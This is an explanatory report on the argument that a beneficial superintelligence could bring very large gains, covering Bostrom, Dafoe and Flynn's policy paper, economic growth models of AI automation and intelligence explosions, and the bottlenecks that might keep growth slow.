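# The technological opportunity of superintelligence: growth, space settlement, better lives and the ceiling on attainable value

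## What is the claim about superintelligence and technological opportunity?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human cognitive ability in almost all fields, including scientific research. It would have the kind of lead over people that chess programs already have, but only in chess. Writers on the subject often focus on its dangers. Some also ask what humanity could gain from a superintelligence that was kept beneficial, and whether the size of that gain should affect what governments do before it is built.

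*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) gives a compact version of the case for very large gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote it with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. They revised it substantially in 2018, and Oxford University Press published it in 2020 as a chapter of a book on the ethics of AI. They argue that superintelligent AI would take over most labour and speed up research, which would bring technology closer to the limits of what is physically possible. Such technology would let people use the resources of space and live longer, better lives. Both kinds of improvement have a very high ceiling and could come quickly, so they argue that it is especially important not to squander the chance.

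All of this depends on the assumption that superintelligence arrives this century. Bostrom and colleagues do not argue that this is likely, and they write that a reader who thinks the assumption mistaken can treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. The abstract of the first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, describes superintelligence as something that "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". The revised abstract is more cautious and calls it a "speculative prospect". A footnote in the revised version cites two surveys of AI researchers, in which the majority thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or by 2060, and gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Those opinions are now old, and the argument does not depend on them.

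### From cheap labour to mature technology

Bostrom and colleagues' first premise is that cheap, generally intelligent machines could substitute for almost all human labour. They make one exception, for goods that customers want because a person made them. The machines have to be cheap because an accountant would keep their job if a machine that could do it cost ten times their wage. The machines could also do scientific research and invention, including research on AI itself. Early superintelligent systems might therefore quickly build better ones, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

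The paper describes what this would do to an economy using the production-possibility frontier, the set of the largest combinations of goods that an economy could produce with its resources and technology. W. W. Norton's *What Is a Production Possibilities Frontier?* explains it with a society that makes only pizzas and wings. The society can make 70 pizzas and 90 wings, or 50 pizzas and 150 wings. It cannot make some larger combinations, however well it organises its kitchens, because it lacks the ingredients, cooks or know-how.

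Economic growth moves that boundary outward. In an aircraft example from a Macmillan textbook, an economy that used to build 25 large airliners and 20 small jets becomes able to build 30 airliners and 25 jets. The textbook gives two basic sources of such a shift, which are more factors of production (land, workers, machines, skills) and better technology. It also notes that over three decades the biggest technical advances in the United States came in information technology, yet Americans used the resulting growth to buy bigger houses and eat out more. An advance in one field can let an economy produce more of something quite different, so superintelligence would not have to begin with rockets or medicine to yield more of both.

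The paper expects superintelligence to push the frontier much further and far faster than normal, partly through total factor productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines as output per unit of combined inputs. If a bakery goes from 100 loaves a day to 110 by improving its baking schedule, with the same bakers, ovens and flour, its total factor productivity rises by 10%. If it instead uses 10% more of every input to bake 10% more loaves, its output grows but its total factor productivity doesn't. Superintelligence could raise output in both ways, since additional AI workers are additional inputs and their inventions raise the output from every input. Estimating how fast output could then grow requires growth models; Bostrom and colleagues say only that growth rates might plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

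The argument assumes that superintelligence, through rapid research, would bring civilisation closer, perhaps much closer, to what the paper calls technological maturity. This means having capabilities that give a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. An electric kettle is already nearly mature in this sense, because most of its electricity goes into heating the water and no future kettle could use much less. In a technologically mature civilisation, almost every process, from farming to surgery, would be as close to its limit as the kettle is.

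According to the discussion page *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The objection is fair for research in particular. A brilliant chemist still has to wait for a reaction to finish, and a machine that knows exactly which drug to test may still have to wait years for the trial results. But the argument about opportunity can hold even if power does not grow in proportion to intelligence. It depends on research running much faster than it does now and continuing to do so until technology is far better than today's. Davis's objection therefore bears more directly on how fast technology improves than on how good it can eventually become.

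### An outer realm and an inner one

Mature technology, on this account, would open two realms. The outer one is the matter and energy beyond Earth. Automated spacecraft would reach it by building copies of themselves from material at their destination, so people would have to build only the first ones. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are within reach, assuming no other civilisation is already using them.

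The inner realm is quality of life. The paper predicts great improvements in health, lifespan and subjective well-being (roughly, how good a life feels to the person living it), along with richer experiences, deeper understanding of oneself and others, and refinement of almost any other aspect of being that people choose to cultivate. None of this requires leaving Earth. A family that sleeps better, argues less and keeps its grandparents healthy to 120 has expanded in the inner sense, whereas building an extension on its house would be outer expansion.

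Bostrom and colleagues use "extensive growth" for outward growth, through more matter, energy and space, and "intensive growth" for inward growth, through better health, longer life and richer experience. Economists call growth extensive if it comes from more inputs, and intensive if it comes from more output per unit of input. The same growth can therefore be extensive in one sense and intensive in the other. If a country doubles its doctors, nurses and hospital beds to improve health, its growth is extensive to an economist but intensive in the paper's sense. An engine that carries twice the cargo on the same fuel is intensive growth to an economist, but if it carries settlers to another star, it contributes to extensive growth in the paper's sense. From here on, this report uses the paper's meanings.

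The next premise is that the ceiling on attainable value is high. This ceiling is the most good, by a stated standard of value, that could be realised with mature technology and all reachable resources. The argument depends on how far the present is below it. A student who has 95 marks out of 100 loses little by skipping a week of revision, while a student who has 5 may lose a great deal. Bostrom and colleagues call the ceiling "surprisingly high", which puts humanity in the second student's position.

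The full conclusion requires both a high ceiling and fast progress towards it. If the ceiling were as high as claimed but reaching it took ten thousand years whatever anybody did, the potential would still be worth protecting, but nobody now alive would have a personal stake in it. If progress were fast but the ceiling were only, say, twice today's standard of living, delay would deprive people of something, but nothing extraordinary.

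### Eventually, and soon enough

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people should think it especially important not to squander this potential. They treat squandering as a form of inefficiency, meaning that some other course would have left someone better off and nobody worse off. Two neighbours are inefficient in this sense if each throws away leftovers that the other would gladly have eaten. The conclusion has two parts. Earth-originating life should eventually reach its full potential for realising values, and the progress should preferably come soon enough that people who exist now, or whoever else is weighing up the possible paths for AI, get to enjoy some of the benefits.

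The chief danger to the first wish is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Unlike a temporary setback, such a loss would also take away all later gains. According to the paper, it is plausible that the risk of AI-caused destruction, including extinction, would not be very small. Superintelligence could therefore fulfill humanity's potential or end it, so "eventually" means more than waiting for the technology to arrive.

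The second wish depends on timing. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, plausibly not long after superintelligence, technology could stop biological ageing and localised accidents from limiting human lifespan. For people who care a great deal about their own or their family's long-term survival, the appeal of a path may then depend on whether it is quick enough to save them. Even if lifespans stayed the same, people alive today would have better lives overall if they spent their last decades in the improved world. A footnote adds the exception that someone who gives little weight to distant years of life might prefer to postpone superintelligence until they are near death, since its arrival could temporarily increase danger.

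How much weight each wish deserves depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes two views. A person-affecting view, in his usage, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we choose. On the person-affecting view, the case for the walnut tree rests on the shade and nuts that the present household will live to enjoy. On the impersonal view, the households of the next two centuries count as well, although nobody can say who they will be. In the choice about superintelligence, the deaths of individuals weigh heavily on the person-affecting view, while existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal view.

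Bostrom (2003) had drawn a similar contrast in *Astronomical Waste*, but defined the person-affecting view slightly more widely, to include people who will come to exist as well as those who already do. He noted that the addition makes little practical difference, because any action with large effects on the future also changes which people are born, so hardly any particular future person is better or worse off because of it. He concluded that someone who wants the greatest possible total of well-being should put safety first, while someone with a person-affecting view must balance safety against speed. His emphasis has since shifted. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the quadrillions who might live in the far future. Bostrom presents this focus as one perspective among several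 and leaves the impersonal analysis for later.

### An argument for people who disagree

Bostrom and colleagues do not choose between these standpoints, or between political ideologies. They use a "vector field" approach, named after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are people's starting values, and the arrows show the direction in which special circumstances should move them. Economic equality is their example. If X is the emphasis that someone thinks states should give to equality today, and Y is the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, then under Y that person should give equality the emphasis f_Y(X), where f is some fairly simple rule. The rule might add a fixed amount to everybody's X, or it might change what people mean by equality, because some kinds of inequality cease to matter and others come to matter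 more. The method is useful only if f follows a pattern, rather than being a lookup table with a separate answer for every ideology. The paper also excludes any advice that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as a general recommendation to put more effort into attacking one another.

For technological opportunity, Y is the high ceiling together with the fast climb, X is the importance a person already attaches to not wasting technical progress, and f raises X. An enthusiast for technology and a sceptic would still disagree, but each would care more about the matter than before. A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, takes the method to mean simply that facts matter separately from values. A commenter there replied that the facts must matter in a shared way, and that they may have quite different implications for someone who thinks about material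 consumption and someone who thinks about dignity and relationships. This is the method's weak point when applied to opportunity, because the increase in concern is large for anyone who prizes health, knowledge, pleasure or a large number of good lives, which technology and resources can supply, but small for someone whose main hope is that a particular valley stays as it is. Bostrom and colleagues claim relevance for a wide range of positions but not all, which is as much as the method can support.

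As of October 2026, superintelligence in this sense was still hypothetical, and no AI system could replace almost all human labour. Writing that year, Bostrom treated the launch of superintelligence as a future decision and asked how long it would be worth waiting for safer methods before launching it.

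## How could superintelligent AI make output grow much faster?

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three. Economists call growth on that scale explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the word for growth about ten times what is typical in today's frontier economies. Bostrom and colleagues go further, suggesting that growth rates might rise by several orders of magnitude. A simple growth model shows what limits growth now, and why AI that could do people's work might remove that limit.

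### An economy that cannot manufacture workers

Economists commonly write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α, often set to one third, measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a bakery, the ovens are capital and the bakers are labour. If the owner doubles the ovens but keeps the same bakers, an α of one third means she gets only 26% more bread, because the bakers can't tend all the new ovens properly. If she doubles both, she gets twice as much bread as she did originally.

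For the same reason, saving alone cannot keep an economy growing. If an economy's yearly output is worth a third of its capital and it invests 30% of that output, it initially adds 10% to its capital each year. If 5% of its capital wears out each year, its capital grows by 5%. But if the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises more slowly than capital, and so does investment, which is a fixed share of output. Wear rises in proportion to capital, so it eventually catches up with investment. Growth stops when capital reaches six times yearly output, at which point each worker produces about 41% more than at the start.

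Any further growth per head has to come from technology. If A rises by 1.25% a year, output per head in the model eventually grows by about 1.9% a year, roughly the usual rate in rich countries. A larger population would raise total output, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up, far longer than it takes to add equipment. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an economy that doubled much faster than every 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in human fertility, unless machines could replace workers.

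### Machines that do the work

Suppose now that AI and robots can do everything the workers did. Firms can then buy labour just as they buy ovens, and L becomes another part of K. If they keep robots and other equipment in a constant proportion, doubling the capital doubles both, and the equation shrinks to

Y = A × K

where A now means yearly output per unit of capital, robots included. Capital grows each year by the share of output invested, multiplied by A, minus depreciation. With the same numbers as before, that is 0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5%. The difference is that the growth no longer fades, because the workforce expands along with everything else.

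| Output per unit of capital (A) | New capital per year | Depreciation | Growth of capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 5% | 5% | about 14 years |
| 2/3 (doubled) | 20% | 5% | 15% | about 4.6 years |
| 4/3 (quadrupled) | 40% | 5% | 35% | about 2 years |

Doubling A triples the growth rate because depreciation stays at 5%. Raising investment from 30% to 60% of output would have the same effect but leave much less to consume.

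The first row shows that if machines replaced every worker but produced no more per unit of capital than the economy does today, growth would be respectable but nowhere near explosive. To reach 30% a year, A would have to be 3.5 times higher. The formula also assumes that output can buy every important input, which is untrue of land and may be untrue of much else. Still, a severalfold rise in A would explain most of the explosive growth, so the argument centres on whether research could raise A that much.

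### Adding research

Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for research in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out term by term. In slightly rearranged form it is

growth rate of A = c × S^λ ÷ A^β

where S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers at the same time, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The second effect is large. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold while the rate of progress stayed about the same, according to research cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford.

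MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. In the long run, productivity then grows 0.75/2.4 times as fast as research effort, or a little under a third as fast. If the research workforce grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 1.25% a year. If the workforce stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

AI could supply the expansion. If machines do the research as well as the baking, research effort grows with the stock of machines. Each doubling of that stock eventually raises A by about 24%, which makes capital grow faster, so the next doubling comes sooner. If productivity keeps pace with research effort at this long-run ratio, the 5% economy in the table would double its capital in about 11 years, then in about 8, 6, 4 and 3. Its growth would pass 30% a year after about 35 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that twice as many factories would produce more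 than twice the output if the extra AI systems raised efficiency at all. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow this acceleration but not prevent it, as long as output can buy more of every input.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two ways in which growth can explode in such models. If machines do all the production and technology improves at a steady pace, the growth rate keeps rising but output remains finite at every date. If machines also do the research, output can become infinite by a particular date. Economists don't expect output to literally become infinite. The result shows that the model must fail at some point, but not how high output would get before then.

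### Growth has sped up before

A similar loop may already have run once, with people in place of machines. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. According to Ord, Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth over the last million years had been roughly proportional to the population at the time. The loop weakened when prosperous people began to have fewer children. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a 2021 report in which Tom Davidson gave AI the role people had played, so that more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

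The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of jumps. His 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. His later post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives the doubling times as a quarter of a million years, about a thousand years and fifteen years. If another jump shortened the doubling time by the same factor as either earlier jump, output would double every three to twelve weeks. In the abstract of the 2000 paper, Hanson "weakly" suggested that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within the next century.

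In *The Age of Em* (2016), he later described a possible cause of the jump: an economy run by emulations, computer models of particular human brains that could do those people's jobs. Firms could copy such workers as quickly as they could build computers, and he guessed that the economy would double every month or so. Emulations differ from today's AI, but they would have the same effect on the growth model, because factories would make the workers.

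Two past jumps in growth are weak evidence that a third will come, and the early figures are guesses about societies that left no accounts. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who had written a paper on such models, thought the data so bad that elaborate statistics might add little to "hand-wavy verbal debate". AI Impacts finds it unclear whether a forecaster should rely on the long acceleration or the slower growth of recent decades. History does at least show that growth of a few per cent a year is not fixed, since growth was far slower for most of the past.

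### When software improves software

A feedback loop that runs through factories is slow because factories take time to build. A software loop can be faster, since developers can put an improved AI system to work almost as soon as it exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could accelerate in this way while the stock of chips stays about the same. Its co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a plain version of the test, which is whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

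The algebra is short. Let Q be the quality of AI software, and let AI systems do all the AI research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to Q. Put into Jones's equation, with Q in place of A, this gives

growth rate of Q = c × Q^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates as the software improves. If it is smaller, each improvement leads to a weaker one and growth slows. Chan and colleagues state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for the whole economy, because new machines don't contribute to the loop.

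The economy-wide values of 0.75 and 2.4 give an r of about 0.3, far below 1, so the loop would fade. AI research looks more promising. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three of its subfields, although for two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips. If so, the true r for software alone is lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would raise r.

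To see what a favourable r would mean, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next takes 76% as long. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

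The λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, so researchers make one another more productive. With the more usual 0.75 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months instead of 17. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β. The rate of acceleration also depends on the difference between λ and β, which can't be worked out from r alone.

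*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a further problem with counting AI researchers as though they were all alike, which is that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the main researchers behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper distinguishes efficiency, the research output from each unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Gains in efficiency work like population growth among AI researchers, whereas gains in capability open up tasks that no number of weaker systems could do. Ord calls the efficiency model a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

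In Chan and colleagues' example, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" only when capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI speeds up its own progress without extra labour or computing power from outside. Most writers use "intelligence explosion" for any very rapid rise in capabilities.

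Ord shows why infinite growth in AI ability is hard to get even in theory. AI improves in steps, because developers have to finish one system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time. Suppose each generation adds the square of its own ability, so that ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If a generation takes three months, ability rises 1,806-fold in a year. That is far faster than exponential growth, but ability will always be finite. It could reach infinity only if the generation time also shrank towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. But an 1,806-fold rise would offer nearly the same economic opportunity.

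### A century of technology in a decade

AI that is very good at AI research helps most people only if it improves other things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to set off a technology explosion, a large and lasting rise in the pace of technological progress generally. They expect an industrial explosion to follow, in which factories and robots multiply. Their best-known estimate is that during the technology explosion, AI would probably drive a hundred years of progress, at the pace of the last century, in under ten years.

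They first estimate how much research that would take. With their value for λ, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold for progress to run ten times faster. It must then grow by 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over a decade, the initial jump and the yearly growth together multiply research effort by about 620, which is close to doubling every year.

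The supply of AI research effort could grow far faster. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running AI models rises tenfold a year and the hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold, which together expand the "AI population" 25-fold a year. For the decade after AI matches human researchers, the paper's conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop getting larger and that no software feedback loop takes hold. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Under the paper's equation, this raises productivity about fiftyfold, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

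Research needs laboratories as well as thinking. If cognitive work makes up 70% of the input to research and laboratories do not expand at all, the initial jump in cognitive effort has to be almost four times larger, and that effort has to grow about 43% faster afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such constraints by requiring a ten-thousand-fold increase instead of roughly a thousandfold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. They also point out that their claim is about average progress, so mathematics and computer simulation could advance much faster than drug trials.

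A more damaging possibility, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell in a footnote, is that the benefit of extra researchers rises only with the logarithm of their number, because the remaining work consists of experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers would then speed up progress only about 13 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case would then no longer be clear. Nobody has observed research effort growing by such factors, so the choice between this assumption and the usual equation is largely a guess, and it matters more than the generous margins in the rest of the calculation. "A century in a decade" is best read as conditional on the usual equation holding far outside the range in which economists have tested it.

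### Factories that build factories

Under the formula Y = AK, a fiftyfold rise in productivity would make capital double about every seven weeks. Builders need longer than that for most houses, but the formula leaves out construction time, so several researchers have tried to estimate directly how fast an automated industry could copy itself.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. At first, people would still do the manual work, directed by AI. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run organisations would produce about three times as much, and the number of manual workers would double. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold, which they think is possible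 within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using present physical technology could reproduce about once a year. Nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things from the bottom up, might later make this faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach similar speeds with simpler arithmetic. High-tech factories and power stations take one to three years to build, not counting permits. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them worked on making more factories, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. Robots could pay for themselves sooner. A robot working nearly round the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year, which is $250,000 of work annually. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for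 itself in under six months. But this calculation uses today's wages. As robots became common, the price of their work would fall and the payback would take longer, so the calculation is better evidence of how eagerly firms would buy the first robots than of how fast a mature robot industry would grow.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how long an economy would take to reproduce all its own equipment if labour were free. Using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, he arrived at about one year, even with heavy regulation and conservative assumptions (interview with Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of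 how likely one is. That is fair, since the estimate assumes free labour, which does not yet exist.

The robot industry would start from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production currently doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move slowly and precisely, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output. Further expansion has to wait until new factories are built, so the first years of an industrial explosion might look unremarkable.

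MacAskill and Moorhouse use examples from biology to suggest an upper limit on how fast output could grow. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total weight in under a week in ideal conditions, and duckweed can do it in under two days. These examples show that complex things can copy themselves quickly. It is unclear whether a steelworks could ever do so, and building one can also require planning permission.

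Physical output may also grow much faster than measured GDP. When farming became far more productive, Americans did not eat proportionally more, and agriculture's share of US GDP shrank to less than 1%. If robots made manufactured goods almost free, people might spend most of their money on whatever was still scarce. Output of solar panels could double every year while GDP, which weights each product by its price, grew much more slowly.

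### Forecasts, old and recent

The best-known probability estimates for explosive growth are several years old. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, Davidson's 2021 report estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed about a dozen arguments and thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were "about even". They advised against putting much confidence in that estimate because it relied on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone had tested them. Both forecasts show what informed people thought before AI systems began to do much AI research.

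In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh described possible scenarios without assigning them probabilities. They modelled work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simplest first. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all and the economy comes to resemble Y = AK. If enough tasks lie beyond any given level of complexity, people always have work left and labour continues to matter. The growth model cannot show which case is correct because it assumes full automation.

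Many economists gave the subject little attention until recently. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) thought economists should study a technological singularity, although he called it "still science fiction". Four years later, Korinek co-wrote a paper with Chan and others that urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

Projections of AI's effect on GDP range from a gain of a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute this gap mainly to different assumptions. The high projections assume AI that can do almost everything people can do, including research. The low ones assume that firms adopt AI slowly and that demand runs out, and they consider only systems about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. O'Neill and colleagues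 are post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They doubt that explosive growth would be welcome, because they expect the scale of production to outweigh any gains in efficiency and badly damage the environment.

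## What could keep growth slow, and what does the evidence show so far?

In the last section's models, growth becomes explosive when machines take over all the work. The result is very different if they take over only half. A consultant who spends half an hour drafting each report and half an hour checking it finishes one an hour. If a machine makes the drafting ten times faster, each report takes her 33 minutes, and she finishes 1.8 an hour. Even if the machine drafts instantly, she still spends half an hour checking each report, so she can't finish more than two an hour.

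As an equation, this is

Y = 2 ÷ (1/X + 1/Z)

where X is the speed of the automated half of the tasks, Z is the speed of the other half and Y is output. All three start at 1. If X becomes unlimited while Z stays at 1, then 1/X vanishes and Y rises to 2. Most of the gain comes early. Raising X from 1 to 10 increases output by 82%, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only another 9%.

Checking takes half of the consultant's time at first, and 91% of it once drafting is ten times faster. In 1967 William Baumol described a similar effect across whole economies, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, and industries that have not improved must pay those wages too. Their products become more expensive and take up more of people's spending. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation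 for American Innovation, gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while child care has become expensive. It also compares Starbucks baristas in Washington, who earned $17.47 an hour on average, with the average Indian wage of $2 to $3. Most of that difference comes from how much everyone else in Washington produces.

### Weak links

Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calling the slow tasks weak links because they limit the whole chain. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric power, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable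 Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's paper, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The dangers may come sooner, because someone who wants to do harm with AI needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

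Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, give a general formula. Suppose machines become unlimitedly productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all, just as a fifth tyre does not help a car with no engine. When σ is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, and the gain becomes infinite. In the consultant's case, s and σ are both one half.

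| Share of costs automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (all computer-based work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, free and unlimited software would raise US output by about 1%, and machines that did everything a remote worker can do would raise it by less than a fifth. But with a σ of 0.75, automating the same remote work would more than triple output. The formula also leaves out what the displaced office workers do next. If they moved into nursing or building, the rest of the economy would expand too.

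### When machines take over the weak links

One reply is that a superintelligence would do the checking too. By definition it would outperform people in almost all fields, so few cognitive tasks would remain at Z = 1, and few physical tasks would either if robots were good enough. Baumol's disease would even help, because most spending would go to the tasks machines can't yet do, making those the most profitable to automate. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that tasks still needing humans would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

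In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth becomes explosive if machines do every task. The dispute is over how long it will take to automate the last tasks, and whether some will always need people.

To estimate the pace, they first measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. From this measurement, which they call "heroic", they estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation continues in the historical pattern, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075, and that people in 2060 will be 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, projected growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that projection, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some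 essential tasks always need people.

The blogger Bayesian Investor found much of a talk by Jones sensible but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of both their projections on past machines, and anyone who expects superintelligence will doubt that these are a good guide.

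Several decades of slow growth would not settle whether growth will eventually explode. In the historical projection, an economy in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth then explodes in the first economy and slows in the second towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

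Their examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A capable robot could do the rewiring, but it could not replace professional athletes, because fans pay to watch people. Kindergarten teaching might or might not be automated, since some parents would want a human teacher even if a machine taught better. If such preferences permanently kept people doing work that makes up 5% of today's costs, automating the rest could raise output to at most 3.6 times today's level if σ is 0.3, or 20 times if it is 0.5 (last row of the table).

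### Concrete, energy and planning permission

Growth could stay slow for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of workers, such as the time experiments take. A superintelligent wheat breeder would choose better crosses, simulate some of the results and plant thousands of plots at once, but would still have to wait for each harvest. Such waits hardly affect mathematics, but they are extreme in medicine, which needs clinical trials.

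Robots could speed up only part of construction. They could work through the night and end the wait for electricians, which would shorten the one to three years it now takes to build a high-tech factory, but concrete would still need time to harden.

Energy and materials could also run short. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that ordinary growth of 3.5% a year makes an economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that the resources we now use could not support that. At 30% a year, the economy would reach the same size in 13 years, leaving little time to find substitutes. Damon Binder, cited in the last section, gives the most concrete reply. He has designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour, and finds that it could double in a matter of weeks. Nobody has built one, and the design doesn't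 help with land, which AI cannot make more of.

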